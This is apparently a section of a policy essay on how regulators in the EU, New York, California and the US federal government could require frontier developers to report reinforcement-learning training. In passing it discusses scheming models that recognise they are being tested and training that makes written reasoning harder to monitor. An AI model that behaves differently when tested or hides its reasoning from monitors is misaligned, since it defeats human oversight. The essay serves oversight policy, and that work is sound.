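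A **delegated act** would bind every provider that has to keep a technical file. Under Article 53, the Commission can set methods for measuring and calculating items such as compute, so that providers' documentation is comparable and verifiable. A method that produced separate totals for pre-training and RL would fit that purpose. The Commission can also amend Annex XI under the same article as technology develops, and could use that power to add the other three items. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, mentions changing the compute thresholds by delegated act, but that would affect only who reports.

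New York's DIGIT office could add the form through its power over reporting requirements, though there are legal doubts about that power. If it proposed a rule in January, the normal 60-day comment period would end in March. The rule would apply to large frontier developers whether or not they had signed the EU's code.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer each year and recommend changes. The department could recommend counting the compute used to generate rollouts, but it can't change the definitions itself, and the definitions don't determine what a report must contain. The review is still a good occasion to ask legislators to require more in those reports.

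The **federal** route is the least certain. The White House accord's auditors will need a standard, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could publish one that covered RL, though companies would be free to ignore it. An article in Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would legally bind developers. Appeals would go to a supervising agency and then to federal court. Giving such a body real power over all developers would almost certainly require an act of Congress.

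### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these definitions by regulating companies. Their example law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general AI. Each developer would report regularly on new capabilities, dangerous tendencies and the tests it had run. It would also report major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, including a decision to engage in "some new form of training".

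This suits RL well because a developer that spent a year adding RL to a released model would have to report on schedule, and no one would have to decide whether the result was a new model or a "substantially modified" one. It would also keep the number of filers small. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, whereas Epoch AI projects 239 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Sexton (2026) cites that projection in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* when arguing for thresholds that change with capabilities.

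However, a company-wide report would be less useful to anyone studying scheming. If a developer reported only that RL took 40% of its training compute this quarter, readers could not tell whether that compute went into the model running its research or into one that summarises emails. The best rule would probably require companies above a certain size to report on a fixed schedule, and still require the four answers for each important model. California and New York already do part of this with their revenue tests.

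Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach could miss dangerous models from smaller companies. Such a model could come from a firm that does cheap but intensive RL on someone else's open-weight model.

### Secrets, leaks and paperwork

Developers object most to giving away commercial secrets. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic as saying that information about architectures "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks", and they expect companies to guard facts about training in the same way. The worry is reasonable, because a rival that learned that the leading developer had raised RL from 20% to 50% of its compute would have a good idea of where to invest next.

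Developers could give the regulator exact figures, and the public could see only a broad range, such as 30% to 60%, six months later. That would still be more than most developers publish, though arguably less than xAI volunteered about Grok 4. To verify sensitive facts without handing them over, Redwood suggests having an outside evaluator interview employees, who could also contact the evaluator privately if the official account is wrong. States that need the same report could share it over the financial regulators' platform that Narayan proposes.

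None of this removes the risk, because every extra copy of the answers is another target for hackers, and New York's office is only just hiring staff. A regulator that can't protect detailed answers should ask for less precise ones.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry about the burden of policing how companies count compute. Firms would have an incentive to keep models just below a compute threshold, regulators would respond by investigating their training, and the investigations would cost both sides a great deal "without any commensurate gain in actual safety or security". The draft form avoids part of this problem because nothing happens to a company whose RL share passes a particular number. Most of the figures should also take little extra work to produce, since an RL system has to track its rollouts and scores to work.

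Classifying the rewards would take more effort. A developer with 5,000 sets of tasks that spent ten minutes on each would need about 830 hours, roughly two and a half times what the Commerce Department expected a company to spend each year on the federal reports. It could save most of that time if the form covered only the largest sets that together make up 90% of RL tokens. Davies and Bearman rated optimisation pressure on the reasoning 2 out of 5 for how easily a developer could report it. That question has the shortest answer on the form but may be the hardest to answer correctly, because a company can score the reasoning without knowing it, as Anthropic's error showed.

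### Obsolescence and gaming

A reporting form about RL could look as dated in 2029 as one about pre-training does now. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this argument about compute thresholds, and add that the risks may come to depend on particular techniques, including some kinds of RL, that lawmakers can't easily identify in advance. Caputo explains that the earlier rules seemed safe because large pre-training runs need so many chips and so much energy that regulators could track them from outside.

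The best protection is to end the form with an open question about any other method that used more than 5% of training compute or that the developer considers important. That question would have revealed the growth of RL without anyone having to predict it. It would miss a technique that used little compute and that the developer considered unimportant. A review every year or two would help, and a delegated act or a New York rule is easier to revise than a statute.

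Companies might also change their training, or just how they describe it, to improve their answers. They could split a ten-hour task into ten one-hour tasks, or report RL as selected data. Davies and Bearman try to limit gaming by specifying what companies should report without prescribing the test, and by using several measures, so that a company that games one will look inconsistent on another. This is also a reason to ask for RL compute, selected data and task length together. If a developer actually stopped training on ten-hour tasks, that would be a meaningful change, and researchers who worry about long-horizon RL would welcome it.

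Pressure to answer "no" to a question about training on written reasoning could do harm, though. The Frontier Model Forum notes that scoring a model's reasoning steps might make the model safer, even if it makes monitoring harder, and Korbak and colleagues accept that a developer could justify that tradeoff. If every "yes" on the form led to bad headlines, companies might abandon a method that worked. The form should therefore let companies explain their answers, and regulators should avoid treating "no" as a pass.

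### Whether tests would tell regulators more

Davies and Bearman make a more fundamental objection, that regulators learn more from direct measures of how a model behaves than from facts about what caused the behaviour. Test results are easier for outsiders to check and for developers to report, and they bear more directly on whether monitoring works today. On this view, a regulator who wants to know whether a model hides its reasoning should test for that, and needn't ask how much RL the model received.

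For monitoring, this is mostly right. A regulator with an hour to spend would learn more from Astra's monitorability results than from its RL share. But tests are least reliable for scheming models, which may recognise that they are being tested. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online debate about whether companies should commit to test results or to particular designs, one contributor argues that judging monitorability by tests alone will overestimate safety.

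Asking directly also lets a regulator act earlier. Redwood's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* argues that a measure of a model's architecture is easier to define than monitorability, and that people can determine it before training begins, when a developer can still change course. The paper presents the measure as a complement to testing. Similarly, if a developer plans to reward a model using a judge that reads its reasoning, a regulator can object before the run, whereas a test can only find the damage afterwards.

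The two approaches can also be combined. Davies and Bearman want developers to run their tests of faithful reasoning before and after post-training, which would show the training's effect without revealing its method. If reasoning became much less faithful between the two tests, a regulator would have good reason to ask what the training had rewarded, and a much better chance of justifying the question under Article 91.

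Their case against asking about training also depends on outsiders being unable to check the answers. That was a fair assumption for someone reading system cards, but it is weaker for the embedded evaluators they want to repeat their audit, who could compare a developer's answers with its training records.
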